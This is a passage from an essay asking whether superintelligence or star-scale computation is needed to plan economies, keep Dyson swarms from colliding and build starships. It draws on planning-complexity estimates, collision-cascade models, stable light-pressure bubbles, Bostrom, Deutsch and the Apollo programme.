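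Friedrich Hayek thought this missed the main difficulty, which is that knowledge about what people need and what each workshop can do is scattered among millions of people. It changes constantly, and much of it never reaches a planner in usable form. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, even if they don't know why it is scarce. In a 1967 essay, Lange answered that computers could now solve the equations quickly, and described the market as a computing device from before the electronic age.

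The mathematics for testing Lange's answer already existed. According to C4SS's *Mathematical Optimization and the Economic Calculation Problem*, the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed linear programming in 1939 for planning in the plywood industry. A linear program finds the quantities that maximise a total value within the available resources, assuming that costs rise in proportion to output.

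Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, estimated what it would take to plan a whole economy this way. The best guarantee for known methods is a number of steps proportional to

(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε)

where n is the number of quantities to choose, m is the number of constraints and ε is the acceptable error. If m grows along with n, the time grows as n^3.5, so a problem a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times as long.

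The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. A good program on a desktop computer in 2012 could handle that many quantities in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumed it would take one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so a plan must count each product separately in each place. With only a thousand places, the number of quantities rises to 12 billion and the time to 30 billion seconds, or about a thousand years.

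Accepting a rougher plan helps little, because the computing time depends on the error only through its logarithm. Allowing errors of one in a thousand instead of one in a million halves the time. With every known method, calculating just the prices and letting people trade at them is as hard as calculating the whole plan. Fixed costs also make a real economy harder to plan than a linear program is to solve. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and fuel whether it carries one parcel or a full load, and no general method handles such costs efficiently.

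In a follow-up, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), Shalizi said the difficulties were of "scale, not principle", so faster machines would make larger plans possible. He also answered the claim that the computer scientist Paul Cockshott had already shown central planning to be tractable. Cockshott's method adds up the resources needed for a chosen set of outputs, which is fairly easy, but the hard part is choosing what to make and how.

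Better algorithms can reduce the need for computing power. The mathematician Martin Grötschel observed that one production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but only about a minute in 2003. Faster machines accounted for a factor of about 1,000 of the speedup, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. A superintelligence might find further improvements of this kind and so need less computation to produce the same plan.

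However, no algorithm can make up for bad data. *Optimizing things in the USSR* (2016) cites a researcher who complained of spending 90% of his time cleaning data and 10% modelling. Shalizi adds that people lie to planners about what they have and what they can do, and that mathematics offers no good remedy. A superintelligence with sensors on every machine would have less of this problem, unless it consisted of rival minds with reasons to lie to one another.

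Prices mostly spread this computation out rather than avoiding it. According to Shalizi, if planners split the calculation among many processors and ignored most of the connections between them, each processor would behave much like a firm, and the resulting mismatches would resemble the disorder of a market. He also cites work by Rob Axtell showing that people trading in pairs can approach a set of stable prices in a time proportional to n² log(1/ε). For 12 billion quantities, that is about a million billion times fewer steps than the central plan. But the outcome depends on who happens to trade with whom first, and it may be far from what a planner would have chosen.

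A market is therefore computation in the broad sense, but not necessarily in the narrow sense, since merchants traded across continents long before anyone built a calculating machine. So the need to allocate resources does not by itself show that a large civilisation needs computers.

### What the Sun's output would pay for

We can compare these needs with the energy available by using the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. At 300 K, close to room temperature, this limit is kT ln 2, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

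The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so its full output would pay for about 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ erasures a second. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, worked out the limit more carefully. For a star of luminosity L and surface temperature T*, surrounded by computers at temperature T, the greatest rate is

r = C × (1/T − 1/T*), with C = 4L / (3k ln 2)

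For the Sun and a swarm at 300 K, this gives about 1.7 × 10⁴⁷ a second. This is slightly higher than the simple estimate, mainly because radiated heat carries away a third more disorder than that estimate assumes.

Planning a swarm could take almost any amount of computation, depending on the method. Suppose the swarm is at Mercury's distance from the Sun and consists of about 4.2 × 10¹⁶ collectors, the number needed if each covers one square kilometre. The planner chooses one quantity for each collector, has as many constraints as quantities, accepts an error of one in a million and erases 10,000 bits for each step of arithmetic. The table shows how long the calculation would need the Sun's full output, using the simple estimate and treating the proportional formulas as exact.

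| Method | Shalizi's economy, 12 billion quantities | Swarm, 4.2 × 10¹⁶ collectors |
|---|---|---|
| One central plan | 0.6 microseconds | 1.4 billion years |
| Trading in pairs | Less than 10⁻²¹ seconds | 2 nanoseconds |

The figures for a central plan are worst-case limits on running time, and real programs usually finish far sooner. Shalizi's thousand years is extrapolated from the speed of a real program, and the worst-case limit for a desktop computer is much longer. Even so, the table shows that the method matters more than the size of the project. A computer powered by a whole star could replan the Soviet economy more than a million times a second, but it might not finish one central plan for the swarm that supplied its power.

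Local planning takes little energy by comparison. If every collector had its own computer performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, a common estimate for a human brain, all of them together would use about three trillionths of the Sun's output at the Landauer limit. Computers a million times less efficient would use about three millionths.

As a civilisation grows, computation takes a larger share of its energy only if it plans everything together. When a swarm doubles in size, its energy supply and the computation needed for local planning both double, so planning takes the same share of the energy as before. The computation needed for a central plan rises by a factor of 2^3.5, or about 11.

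Even a civilisation that used all of a star's energy could not test every possible plan for a complex project. If testing each plan required erasing only one bit, a year of the Sun's output would power a search through every combination of 181 yes-or-no decisions. A desktop computer testing ten billion plans a second could search every combination of 58 decisions in the same time. A project as complex as a starship involves far more than 181 decisions, so a superintelligence, like people, would have to use shortcuts and settle for plans that were good enough.

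A simpler reason to doubt that building a swarm takes a star's worth of computation is that nobody has that much until they have built one. Humanity's energy use in 2015 could power about 6 × 10³³ erasures a second at the Landauer limit, some 20 trillion times fewer than the Sun's output could. The first stages of any swarm have to be built with roughly the smaller amount. If they required a star's whole output, even a superintelligence couldn't begin, though the finished parts could supply computing power for later stages.

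The demand for computation could still outgrow a planet. Centauri Dreams' *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021) describes a study by Greg Laughlin, Fred Adams and colleagues, who calculated that if computing keeps growing at its present rate, within about a century it will need more power than the Earth receives from the Sun. They see two ways to avoid this without a breakthrough in computing efficiency. The economy could stop depending on ever more computation, or it could stop growing exponentially. A civilisation that did either would not need a whole star's power to run its computers.

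### One mind or many

Light also takes time to cross a swarm. About 25 researchers discussed the consequences at a workshop at MIT in June 2025, described in *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (Curtis, Adams and colleagues, 2026). They focused mainly on artificial minds powered by giant black holes, where messages could take days or years. They estimated the delay around a Sun-like star at about ten minutes.

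A signal takes a little over six minutes to cross the swarm at Mercury's distance. In that time, a processor that takes ten billion steps a second completes almost four trillion. Two collectors approaching each other at one kilometre a second would close a gap of nearly 400 kilometres, so a controller on the far side couldn't prevent a sudden collision. This is a physical version of Hayek's objection, since reports about local conditions are out of date by the time they reach the centre.

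Curtis and colleagues conclude that such a system should avoid depending on close synchronisation. Each part would do as much work as possible with its neighbours and share results with the whole only when necessary, an approach they call "map locally, reduce rarely". Fast controllers could manage individual collectors, a few coordinators could manage each ring, and a much slower layer could set goals for the whole swarm. For very large amounts of data, sending storage devices by spacecraft might be better than sending a signal.

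The participants considered a single coherent mind and a loose federation of minds that sometimes compete. A coherent mind might grow enormous if its design allowed for signal delays, but it would need to keep the same purpose over tens of thousands of years of construction.

Making the computer smaller would reduce the delay but make its heat harder to remove. Sandberg calculated that a solid diamond sphere could have a radius of up to about 9,760 kilometres before its own gravity crushed it. Light would cross such a sphere in 65 milliseconds, but at 300 K its surface could radiate only about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ watts, roughly a billionth of the Sun's output. A civilisation that wants to use a star's whole output for computing at that temperature has to spread its computers out, so most of their decisions must be local.

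This weakens the case that superintelligence is required. If each local mind only has to manage its own neighbourhood, it may not need to be much more capable than a human, or even as capable. The swarm might still count as a collective superintelligence, but its size alone wouldn't show that any of its members was superintelligent.

### Computing as the purpose

Computation is a means of building things, but it could also be the reason for building them. Many arguments that advanced civilisations need computation are about this second role. Sandberg thought people might come to live as software, which would make a giant computer a place to live. Under Dick's principle, greater intelligence is a goal that societies pursue whatever else they are doing. If either is right, advanced civilisations will want enormous computers, but this doesn't mean they need them to build things.

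The best-known design of this kind is the Matrioshka brain, which the computer scientist Robert Bradbury proposed and named after Russian nesting dolls. Several shells of computers surround a star, and each runs on the waste heat of the shell inside it. Wright found that at the Landauer limit the inner shells add nothing. Suppose the inner shell is at temperature T₁ and the outer shell is at a lower temperature T₂. Their combined rate is

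C × (1/T₁ − 1/T*) + C × (1/T₂ − 1/T₁) = C × (1/T₂ − 1/T*)

The terms with T₁ cancel, and the total equals what the outer shell would achieve by itself. With imperfect engines, the inner shells reduce the total. The result could be different for computers that, like today's, use far more energy than the Landauer limit requires. If the energy each calculation uses doesn't depend on temperature, using the same energy several times can increase the total.

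Extra material also brings little benefit. For a large complete shell, the rate of computation grows only as the fourth root of the mass, so doubling the mass adds about 19%. A small amount of material is best placed very close to the star, where the light is most intense. Wright therefore expects Dyson spheres to be fairly small and hot. Ćirković and Bradbury, in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, instead predicted that advanced civilisations would move to the cold outer parts of the Galaxy, where each joule allows more computation. They assumed that such civilisations care above all about efficient computing. The disagreement is partly about whether the scarce resource is material, which would favour heat, or energy, which would favour cold.

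Laughlin and Adams imagined a computer made from the dust of dying stars instead of from planets. Some of these stars blow off large amounts of carbon-rich dust, which could assemble into tiny processors that communicate by radio. The cloud of processors would extend 220 times as far from its star as the Earth is from the Sun and process up to 3 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second. Its builders would have to replace it about every 300 years as the material drifted away.

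A megastructure could have purposes other than computation, though. Dyson first imagined his swarm as a place to live. Besides computers, Wright considers biospheres and powerful radio transmitters, neither of which would require vast computation once running, except perhaps to keep its parts from colliding.

The demand for computing has already produced plans for structures in space. On January 30, 2026, SpaceX applied to launch up to a million satellites as orbital data centres, at altitudes between 500 and 2,000 kilometres. According to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), the company called the system a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that uses the full power of its star. If each satellite ran on 100 kilowatts, a million of them would use 100 gigawatts, or about one part in four quadrillion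 of the Sun's output. SpaceX made the proposal without a superintelligence or star-powered computers to plan it.

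## Whether a megastructure can last without active control

The parts of a swarm must avoid colliding, which is probably the strongest concrete reason to think a megastructure needs computation. Armstrong and Sandberg mentioned the problem but did not consider it a major difficulty. Whether they were right depends on how long a swarm would last without steering and how much computation steering takes.

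### Two months and two days

Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, considered a swarm whose elements (the separate objects that make it up) follow random orbits with no guidance. On average, a given element will go without a collision for about

t = (P / 2πF) × (r / R)

where P is the orbital period, F is the fraction of the star that the swarm covers, R is the swarm's radius and r is its thickness. So the collision time is roughly the orbital period divided by the fraction covered. In one orbit an element travels 2π times the swarm's radius. If the swarm is dense enough to block the star's light over a distance of one radius, an element travelling that far through it can also expect to hit something, so it should have about six collisions per orbit. For a full swarm at the Earth's distance from a Sun-like star, that means one every two months.

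Any one element goes two months on average before a collision. The first collision anywhere would take only a few thousandths of a second with a billion elements, because they are all at risk at once.

The swarm as a whole also lasts much less than two months, because each crash produces fragments that cause more crashes. This is a collisional cascade. At 30 kilometres a second, two colliding elements break into pieces too small to shatter a third. But the pieces dig craters in other elements and throw out larger chunks, and some of those chunks can shatter an element. Lacki simulated the process for objects of widely different masses and found that most of the original elements are gone after about

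t / [1 + (v/s)^(5/3) / 80]

where v is the collision speed and s measures the strength of the material, expressed as a speed. Lacki took s to be 0.32 kilometres a second, for elements somewhat tougher than today's satellites. The collisions are then 94 times faster than s, and the swarm lasts a twenty-fifth of the collision time.

The table compares a full swarm with the sparsest one Lacki considered, which has 340 objects as wide as the Earth. It takes roughly that many for distant observers in every direction to see an object pass in front of the star.

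| | Full swarm | 340 Earth-sized objects |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of the star covered | All of it | About one part in 6.5 million |
| First collision anywhere | Almost at once | A few thousand years |
| Average wait for a given element | Two months | A million years |
| Most elements destroyed | 2.3 days | 41,000 years |

These are order-of-magnitude figures, since the simulation treats the swarm as uniform and gives every fragment the same strength. But better materials wouldn't change the outcome for a full swarm. Lacki estimates that s can't exceed about 11 kilometres a second for anything held together by chemical bonds. By the same formula, a swarm at that limit would last about two months instead of two days. Moving the swarm closer to the star would shorten its life. At Mercury's distance, the formulas give a collision time of two weeks and a lifetime of about six hours.

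### Why orderly orbits help only for a time

A sensible builder would organise the elements, most obviously into nested rings, rather than scatter them at random. Many elements would follow one another around each ring. Two circular orbits of the same size around a star always cross if they are tilted differently, so each ring needs its own distance from the star. Lacki expects builders to change the tilt gradually from one ring to the next, so that neighbouring elements move in nearly the same direction and any collisions are gentle.

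It is hard, though, to fit in many rings without any crossing. If the elements can tumble, the rings have to be at least an element's width apart. I estimate roughly that even rings packed edge to edge, in a shell as thick as its own radius, would cover only about half the star. Thin collectors that always face the star could sit closer together, but something has to keep them facing it. If a swarm has so many rings that some cross, elements have to pass through the gaps between those in other rings.

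Even while the rings stay apart, elements in the same ring can collide, because small differences in speed let some catch up with others. These collisions are frequent because each ring is so crowded, but at first they are too slow to do much damage. If disturbances keep increasing the differences in speed, the collisions can become destructive before neighbouring rings overlap. Once the rings overlap, their orderly arrangement does little to delay collisions between them. Neighbours approach one another more slowly than they would on random orbits, but they are also packed more densely, and the two effects cancel. Even gentle collisions are then dangerous, because elements that bounce off one another enter new orbits and hit others faster. Lacki estimates that this could randomise and destroy the whole swarm within perhaps tens of collision times. Wide gaps between groups of rings would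 slow the process.

Several things push the rings out of place. The table shows roughly how long each takes to alter orbits at the Earth's distance from a Sun-like star.

| Disturbance | Time |
|---|---|
| The swarm's own gravity, at 47 Earth masses | 7,000 years |
| A companion star like Alpha Centauri B | 9,000 years |
| Jupiter | 150,000 years |
| The swarm's own gravity, at one Earth mass | 330,000 years |
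| Venus | 780,000 years |
| Uneven heat radiation from thin iron plates | At least 1.5 million years |

Jupiter is a particular threat to a swarm that covers the star in every direction, because some of the swarm's rings must be steeply tilted. If a ring is tilted more than 39 degrees from Jupiter's orbit, Jupiter's pull gradually stretches its circular orbits into long ellipses with little tilt, then turns them back. The stretched orbits cross the other rings. Builders could avoid this by leaving the steep tilts empty, and the swarm could still intercept up to 63% of the star's light. They could also remove the planets. Lacki calculates that this would take a few days of the Sun's energy output for a planet like Earth and decades of it for one like Jupiter. Even then, passing stars would nudge the orbits. A dense swarm might have millions of rings, so an orbit that strayed by well under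 150 kilometres could cross its neighbour's.

An orderly swarm could plausibly survive for thousands to millions of years after its builders stopped maintaining it, if collisions within its rings stayed gentle. That is much longer than two days, but short compared with the life of a star. A Sun-like star would blow away the dust from a ruined swarm, so astronomers who see an empty sky could easily be missing civilisations that built swarms and died out.

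### Satellites around the Earth

The satellites around the Earth are a very sparse swarm, and they already depend on steering. *An Orbital House of Cards* (Thiele, Heiland and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure of this dependence called the CRASH Clock. It estimates how soon a serious collision would become likely in low orbit if every satellite stopped manoeuvring, or if operators lost track of where things were.

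The calculation divides low orbit into shells one kilometre thick, counts the objects in each, and treats them like randomly moving particles in a gas. It counts a possible collision whenever two satellites would pass within 10 metres of each other, or a satellite and a piece of debris within 5 metres. The clock fell from 164 days in January 2018 to 5.5 days in June 2025 and 2.5 days on May 4, 2026, mostly because of the launch of very large constellations such as SpaceX's Starlink.

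The number of days depends heavily on what distance counts as a close pass. With distances about half as large, Thiele and colleagues get 701 days for 2018 and 23 days for 2025, but the downward trend is similar. They also checked the gas approximation by simulating the satellites' actual orbits, and the two methods gave rates of close passes that agreed to within a factor of two.

The clock measures the wait for the first collision anywhere, so it should be compared with a full swarm's few thousandths of a second, not its two months. It also doesn't measure a cascade, in which collisions cause runaway growth of debris. In low orbit that takes decades to centuries, partly because there are so few objects and partly because the thin upper atmosphere drags fragments down. A swarm around a star would have no air to remove fragments this way.

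Satellites manoeuvre to avoid these collisions. Starlink satellites made 148,696 avoidance manoeuvres between June 1 and November 30, 2025, according to a SpaceX report cited by Thiele and colleagues. That is about 300,000 a year, or 36 per satellite, and one every 1.8 minutes across the constellation.

### What steering would cost

Take again the swarm of about 4.2 × 10¹⁶ one-square-kilometre collectors at Mercury's distance. Suppose each has a computer that performs 10⁹ operations a second, on chips that manage 10¹² operations per joule. Both figures are assumptions. The computers would then use

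4.2 × 10¹⁶ × 10⁹ / 10¹² = 4.2 × 10¹³ watts

This is more than twice the power humanity used in 2015, but only about one ten-trillionth of the Sun's output. Each element would use a thousandth of a watt for computing and receive nine billion watts of sunlight.

An element could need very little computing because it only has to track objects that might reach it before it can get out of the way. Sunlight could move it, since light exerts pressure on a mirror and the mirror can change that pressure by turning edge-on. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a mirror as heavy as Armstrong and Sandberg's half-millimetre sheet of iron could move a kilometre, its own width, in about three hours.

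The number of objects that could reach an element within three hours depends on how orderly the swarm is. In well-kept rings, neighbours would drift past one another at less than a metre a second, so an element would need to track only objects within about 11 kilometres. Even in tightly packed rings, there would be at most a few hundred of these, and a computer performing 10⁹ operations a second could devote over two million a second to each. On random orbits, objects would arrive at nearly 50 kilometres a second, and about ten billion elements would be close enough to reach it in that time, too many for the same computer to track. The low estimate therefore applies only to an orderly swarm, and much of the steering would be needed to keep it orderly.

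The estimate covers only the calculation. Elements would also need sensors, radios, motors to tilt the mirrors, and repairs. Those that couldn't steer by sunlight would need propellant. But even if all this took a megawatt per element, that would be only about a hundredth of a percent of the power each one receives.

A harder problem is that an element dodging one neighbour can move into the path of another. *Instability of Self-Driving Satellite Mega-Constellation* (2024) gives an example in which avoiding one piece of debris from a destroyed Soviet satellite causes 27 further manoeuvres within Starlink. Of the knock-on manoeuvres it examines, 97% involved satellites on different orbits approaching the point where those orbits cross. This is a good reason to doubt that tracking neighbours is always enough, and to use rings that don't cross, which would remove most encounters of this kind.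 Nobody has tested neighbour-by-neighbour control on anything close to 10¹⁶ objects.

### Designs that hold themselves in place

Some structures might not need steering. A structure is passively stable if the forces on it push it back whenever it moves slightly out of place.

A solid ring around a single star is not passively stable, as James Clerk Maxwell showed in the 1850s while studying Saturn's rings. McInnes (2025), in *Ringworlds and Dyson spheres can be stable*, found an exception that applies only where two large bodies orbit each other. A rigid ring or shell around the smaller body can then be stable for certain sizes and mass ratios. The analysis leaves out the strength of materials, which is the main reason to think nobody could build such a structure.

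Light pressure is more promising. If a reflector is thin enough, sunlight can hold it up against the Sun's gravity, so it can hover without orbiting. Many such reflectors together are called a Dyson bubble. Around the Sun, each reflector could weigh at most about 1.5 grams per square metre, including anything it carried. Hovering reflectors don't cross paths, which removes the main cause of collisions. However, light pressure and gravity both weaken with the square of the distance from the Sun, so if they balance at one distance, they balance at every distance. A reflector that gets a small push therefore keeps drifting.

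McInnes (2026), in *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable*, showed that a dense enough bubble corrects this drift. The inner reflectors shade the outer ones, so light pressure falls off faster than gravity. The net outward force on a reflector is proportional to

(βe^(−μx) − 1) / x²

where x is the distance from the star, β is the ratio of light pressure to gravity without any shading, and μ is how strongly the cloud dims the light. At the balance point, βe^(−μx) equals 1. A reflector that drifts outwards gets less light and falls back, while one that drifts inwards gets more and rises. The bubble could also adjust as its star slowly brightened, by expanding a little. Lacki had calculated that hovering reflectors without this protection would be blown out of the solar system within about 100,000 years.

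A similar method works for a single giant mirror hovering to one side of a star. McInnes found that a uniform disc is always unstable, but a lightweight mirror with a heavy rim is stable if it hovers far enough from the star. Such a mirror could intercept up to a third of the star's light. Light pressure might also make orbiting swarms safer by letting reflectors circle in parallel planes above and below the star instead of on tilted orbits that cross.

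These results come from a simple model of small disturbances, which assumes that each reflector keeps facing the right way, perhaps by spinning. Light scattered within the bubble can destabilise its outer edge, although the bubble's own gravity helps to hold it together. The model also has no friction, so a reflector knocked out of place would swing back and forth indefinitely, and repeated knocks could add up. Comets would still pass through the bubble. Lacki (2026), in *Dust to Dust*, called the bubble an elegant solution but warned that the balance could fail as the reflectors wore out or lost their orientation.

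I think McInnes's work shows that, under known physics, not every megastructure needs active control, but it doesn't yet show that a real bubble would last for millions of years.

### What the controller has to be able to do

A dense swarm of freely orbiting collectors needs constant control. In practice, that requires computation in the narrow sense, because nothing else is likely to track hundreds of neighbours reliably. This supports a weak form of the necessity claim, limited to one kind of megastructure, but not the claim that the controller must be superintelligent. Each collector has to measure where its neighbours are, predict where they will be in a few hours and tilt a mirror. Starlink's satellites already do a simpler version of this.

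The failures in Earth orbit so far have also had little to do with a lack of intelligence. Thiele and colleagues attribute the 2009 collision between an Iridium satellite and a dead Russian one mainly to operators having too little information about manoeuvre plans. In 2019, a European satellite had to dodge a Starlink satellite because a bug in SpaceX's alert system had hidden the danger. During a solar storm in May 2024, nearly half of the active satellites in low orbit manoeuvred within three days, which made collisions very hard to predict. Better minds might write better software, but in these cases operators needed accurate information and systems that kept working.

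Reliability would be much harder over millions of years. Lacki suggests that robots able to copy themselves could tend the swarm, collect the fragments after each crash and turn them into new elements. They would lose some material as fine dust and might have to mine more. They might also evolve over many generations until they no longer looked after the swarm. Preventing that would require accurate copying and regular checks for faults, and it isn't obvious that designing either would take more than human intelligence.

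## Whether biological minds could suffice

If the controllers of a swarm don't have to be superintelligent, perhaps its designers don't have to be either. A common objection to the claim that superintelligence is necessary is that ordinary minds, with enough time, numbers and cooperation, could do whatever a superintelligence does, only more slowly.

How well ordinary minds could substitute for a superintelligence depends on which of Bostrom's three forms they have to match. Extra time can make up for a speed superintelligence's faster thinking, except in emergencies. Extra people who cooperate well can make up for the size of a collective superintelligence. A quality superintelligence is harder to replace, because if building a starship took an idea that no human could have or follow, even a million years of human effort wouldn't be enough.

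### The wise-singleton threshold

Bostrom makes the case for time and cooperation in *Superintelligence*. He defines a singleton as a political structure that is well coordinated internally and has no external opponents. A wise singleton is also patient and good at avoiding existential risks, which could cause extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. A set of capabilities exceeds the "wise-singleton sustainability threshold" if and only if a patient, risk-aware system with those capabilities could colonise and re-engineer a large part of the accessible universe, provided it faced no intelligent opposition or competition.

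Bostrom thinks humanity is already above this threshold but lacks unity and wisdom. A wise singleton with only today's technology and intelligence could start by improving its education and how it makes decisions, and put off riskier technologies until it had reviewed them thoroughly. He suggests that people may have passed the threshold by 20,000 years ago, when they had stone axes and fire, though he admits that no singleton could realistically have formed then.

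The condition of patience assumes that the singleton lasts. For a 3,000-year project to have at least an even chance of finishing, the risk of a permanent end to the work must stay below about 1 in 4,300 a year. The risk from natural disasters is probably lower than that. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, and it would have had only a 5% chance of surviving this long if natural disasters had a 1 in 100,000 chance of wiping it out each year. (Only survivors can make this calculation, so it may be too optimistic.) Most of the danger would come from people, through wars or dangerous inventions. The other two conditions exclude that danger by assumption, because a singleton has no rival to fight or race against and knows which inventions to delay.

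Time helps biological minds because knowledge accumulates. *Superintelligence 8*, another post from the reading group on Bostrom's book, quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. Most of the growth in brain size happened before humans appeared, yet no earlier animal had anything like human power. A commenter on the post suggested that human intelligence is only slightly above the level needed to pass knowledge down and build on it, and that the rest of human power comes from culture.

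But accumulation isn't automatic. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), Deutsch, a physicist who founded the theory of quantum computing, points out that people capable of invention lived through hundreds of thousands of years in which almost nothing changed. He blames cultures that punished any departure from tradition. Small populations may also have contributed, though he thinks they were never the main factor. If he is right, Bostrom's conditions could work against each other, because a society with no rivals that spends centuries postponing risky technology might stop inventing altogether.

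Even if all the conditions held, the threshold wouldn't refute the claim that superintelligence is necessary, because Bostrom's singleton would only delay machine intelligence and might still build a superintelligence to complete the work.

### Universal explainers

Deutsch also argues that a human brain can think anything an AI can, "subject only to limitations of speed or memory capacity", and that technology can equalise speed and memory. He reasons that all thinking is a form of computation, that any computer with a universal set of elementary operations can emulate any other, and that brains have such a set.

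The discussion thread *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* reproduces an earlier version of this argument from David Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity*. The astronomer Martin Rees had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond us, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replied that if our brains are merely too slow or too small, computers can help, just as pencil and paper have for centuries. If no such aid could remove the obstacle, then Rees is claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which Deutsch compares to believing in the supernatural. Deutsch holds that humans are universal explainers, able to understand anything that anyone can.

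The second half of this dilemma looks weak. A fact could have a natural explanation that is too long for a human to take in. One participant in the thread gave the example of a small child who could learn every symbol manipulation that advanced mathematics requires without knowing what the symbols were for. Similarly, a person with a pencil might carry out every step of a superintelligence's reasoning without understanding it. Another participant objected that truly universal computers need unlimited memory, and someone else replied that people can make more whenever they need it.

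*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025), a blog post, argues that Deutsch confuses what a system could do in principle with how well it performs. Two computers can both be universal while one is far too slow to be useful. Suppose all eight billion people emulated an AI by hand, each doing one operation every ten seconds without a break. If the AI ran at the speed of a human brain, again taken as 10¹⁵ operations a second, they would need about two weeks to emulate one second of its thought. At 10²⁰ operations a second, the figure used in Hein's *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization* (2016), they would need about 4,000 years.

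Biological minds would also make mistakes. Someone who gets one step in a thousand wrong has a 37% chance of finishing a thousand-step calculation correctly, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of finishing ten thousand steps correctly. People can fix this by checking each other's work. If a second person independently repeats each step and the two compare answers, an error gets through only when both are wrong at once, which happens in at most one step in a million. This takes a little more than twice the work and raises the chance of completing ten thousand steps correctly to 99%.

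So Deutsch's argument is stronger support for the claim that people could eventually understand a starship than for the claim that they could think of one quickly. It also relies on technology to make up for slow brains, so it is an argument about people aided by computers. The designs that engineers have proposed so far have a great many parts but no obviously incomprehensible ideas, and people are used to dividing that kind of work among themselves.

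### What Apollo took

The Apollo programme, which landed twelve people on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, shows how far ordinary minds can get by dividing the work. At its peak it employed about 400,000 people at some 20,000 companies and universities, and nobody could have understood every part of it in detail.

The Apollo programme used little computing by today's standards. Each lunar mission carried two guidance computers, one in the command module and one in the lander. Each could do about 40,000 additions a second and had about four kilobytes of working memory. In Houston, five IBM mainframes each ran roughly a million instructions a second. Engineers solved some of the hardest problems by testing rather than calculation. When violent pressure waves kept destroying the Saturn V rocket's main engine, engineers fired full-size engines about 2,000 times, setting off small bombs inside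 some of them to check that the waves died out in new designs.

Whether people could have replaced the computers depended mostly on how soon each answer was needed.

| Task | Time available | Possible by hand? |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a route to the Moon | Months or years | Yes, with enough staff |
| Checking an orbit before launch | Days | Yes |
| Working out a course correction from tracking data | Hours | Perhaps, with simpler methods and less accuracy |
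| Recalculating the lander's descent | Two seconds | No |
| Deciding which thrusters should steady the lander | A tenth of a second | No, though a simpler machine might do it |

In a real example of the second task, the mathematician Katherine Johnson spent a day and a half in 1962 with a desk calculator, checking the computer's figures for John Glenn's flight around the Earth. But clerks couldn't have done the computer's work during the Moon landing. Matching one guidance computer at ten seconds per addition would have taken 400,000 of them, as many people as worked on the whole Apollo programme, and they couldn't have passed their results to one another in time. The uncrewed Surveyor craft landed on the Moon without a programmable computer, but their control circuits were also machines built to calculate.

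Apollo therefore supports a weak version of the necessity claim, that some feats need computers because they leave people no time to think. But Apollo used very little computation, and its computers only followed methods that people had worked out.

Keeping a project going for centuries may be harder than doing the calculations. NASA cancelled its last three planned Moon landings as budgets fell. But people can resume a project after a very long break, as they did with Cologne Cathedral. Builders started it in 1248, stopped in about 1560, resumed in 1842 using a surviving medieval drawing of the front, and finished in 1880. A sparse swarm might survive a break like that, but a dense one would need something to keep steering it, and a starship's crew couldn't stop work at all.

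### Ships full of people

Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a spaceship with human couples, life support, large databases and a factory would count as a replicating probe, since it could copy itself through manufacturing and childbirth. They chose a small machine for their own plan because the crewed version would weigh thousands of tonnes, could not accelerate hard and would have many social problems.

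A ship of thousands of tonnes may be far too small for a long trip. In 2025 the Initiative for Interstellar Studies, through its Project Hyperion competition, asked teams of architects, engineers and social scientists to design a generation ship, on which people would live and die before their descendants arrived. It was to carry about 1,000 people for 250 years. The winning design, Chrysalis, would be 58 kilometres long, weigh 2.4 billion tonnes and take about 400 years to reach Proxima Centauri. It would have room for 2,400 people but a planned population of about 1,500. Before departure, the first generations would spend 70 to 80 years in an isolated base in Antarctica to get used to the life.

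That comes to 1.6 million tonnes per person. At about 1% of the speed of light, the ship's kinetic energy would equal some 23,000 years of humanity's energy use at the 2015 rate, and a rocket would need more than that to start and stop it. No civilisation like ours could power such a ship, but one with even the beginnings of a Dyson swarm could do so easily, since collectors that caught a millionth of the Sun's light would gather the equivalent of the ship's kinetic energy in nine hours.

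Keeping the passengers alive may be harder than moving them. In *Pancosmorio (world limit) theory of the sustainability of human migration and settlement* (2023), Irons and Irons argue that people can't live indefinitely away from Earth without something like Earth's whole ecosystem. Machines that make air and recycle water wear out, and somebody has to supply the spare parts. Natural cycles on Earth do the same jobs and renew themselves. The paper sorts settlements into four levels:

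| Level | What the settlement has | Support it needs from Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Self-renewing natural cycles, enough land and power, and a robust, varied ecosystem | None |
| 2 | The cycles, land and power, but a fragile ecosystem | Occasional supplies |
| 3 | The cycles, but too little land or power | Regular supplies |
| 4 | None of these | Everything |

A starship would have to reach level 1, because no supplies could follow it. Irons and Irons estimate that this takes at least 65,100 square metres per person (a square 255 metres on a side) and 334 watts per square metre. The 1,500 people on Chrysalis would need about 98 square kilometres and 33 gigawatts.

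The figure for land is the Earth's surface area, oceans included, divided by its population, so it doesn't measure what people need. The same calculation for 1900 would have given almost five times as much per person. The power requirement is also easier to meet than it looks, because a ship could bring fuel for fusion with it. Irons and Irons argue that settlements can't be sustained too far from the Sun without another source of power, and that a ship couldn't scoop up enough hydrogen on the way to run on fusion. But if the ship could use a third of the energy that fusion releases, supplying 33 gigawatts for 400 years would take about 3,700 tonnes of fuel, a negligible part of Chrysalis's mass. Nobody has a working fusion power plant yet, so this shows only that fuel wouldn't be the obstacle.

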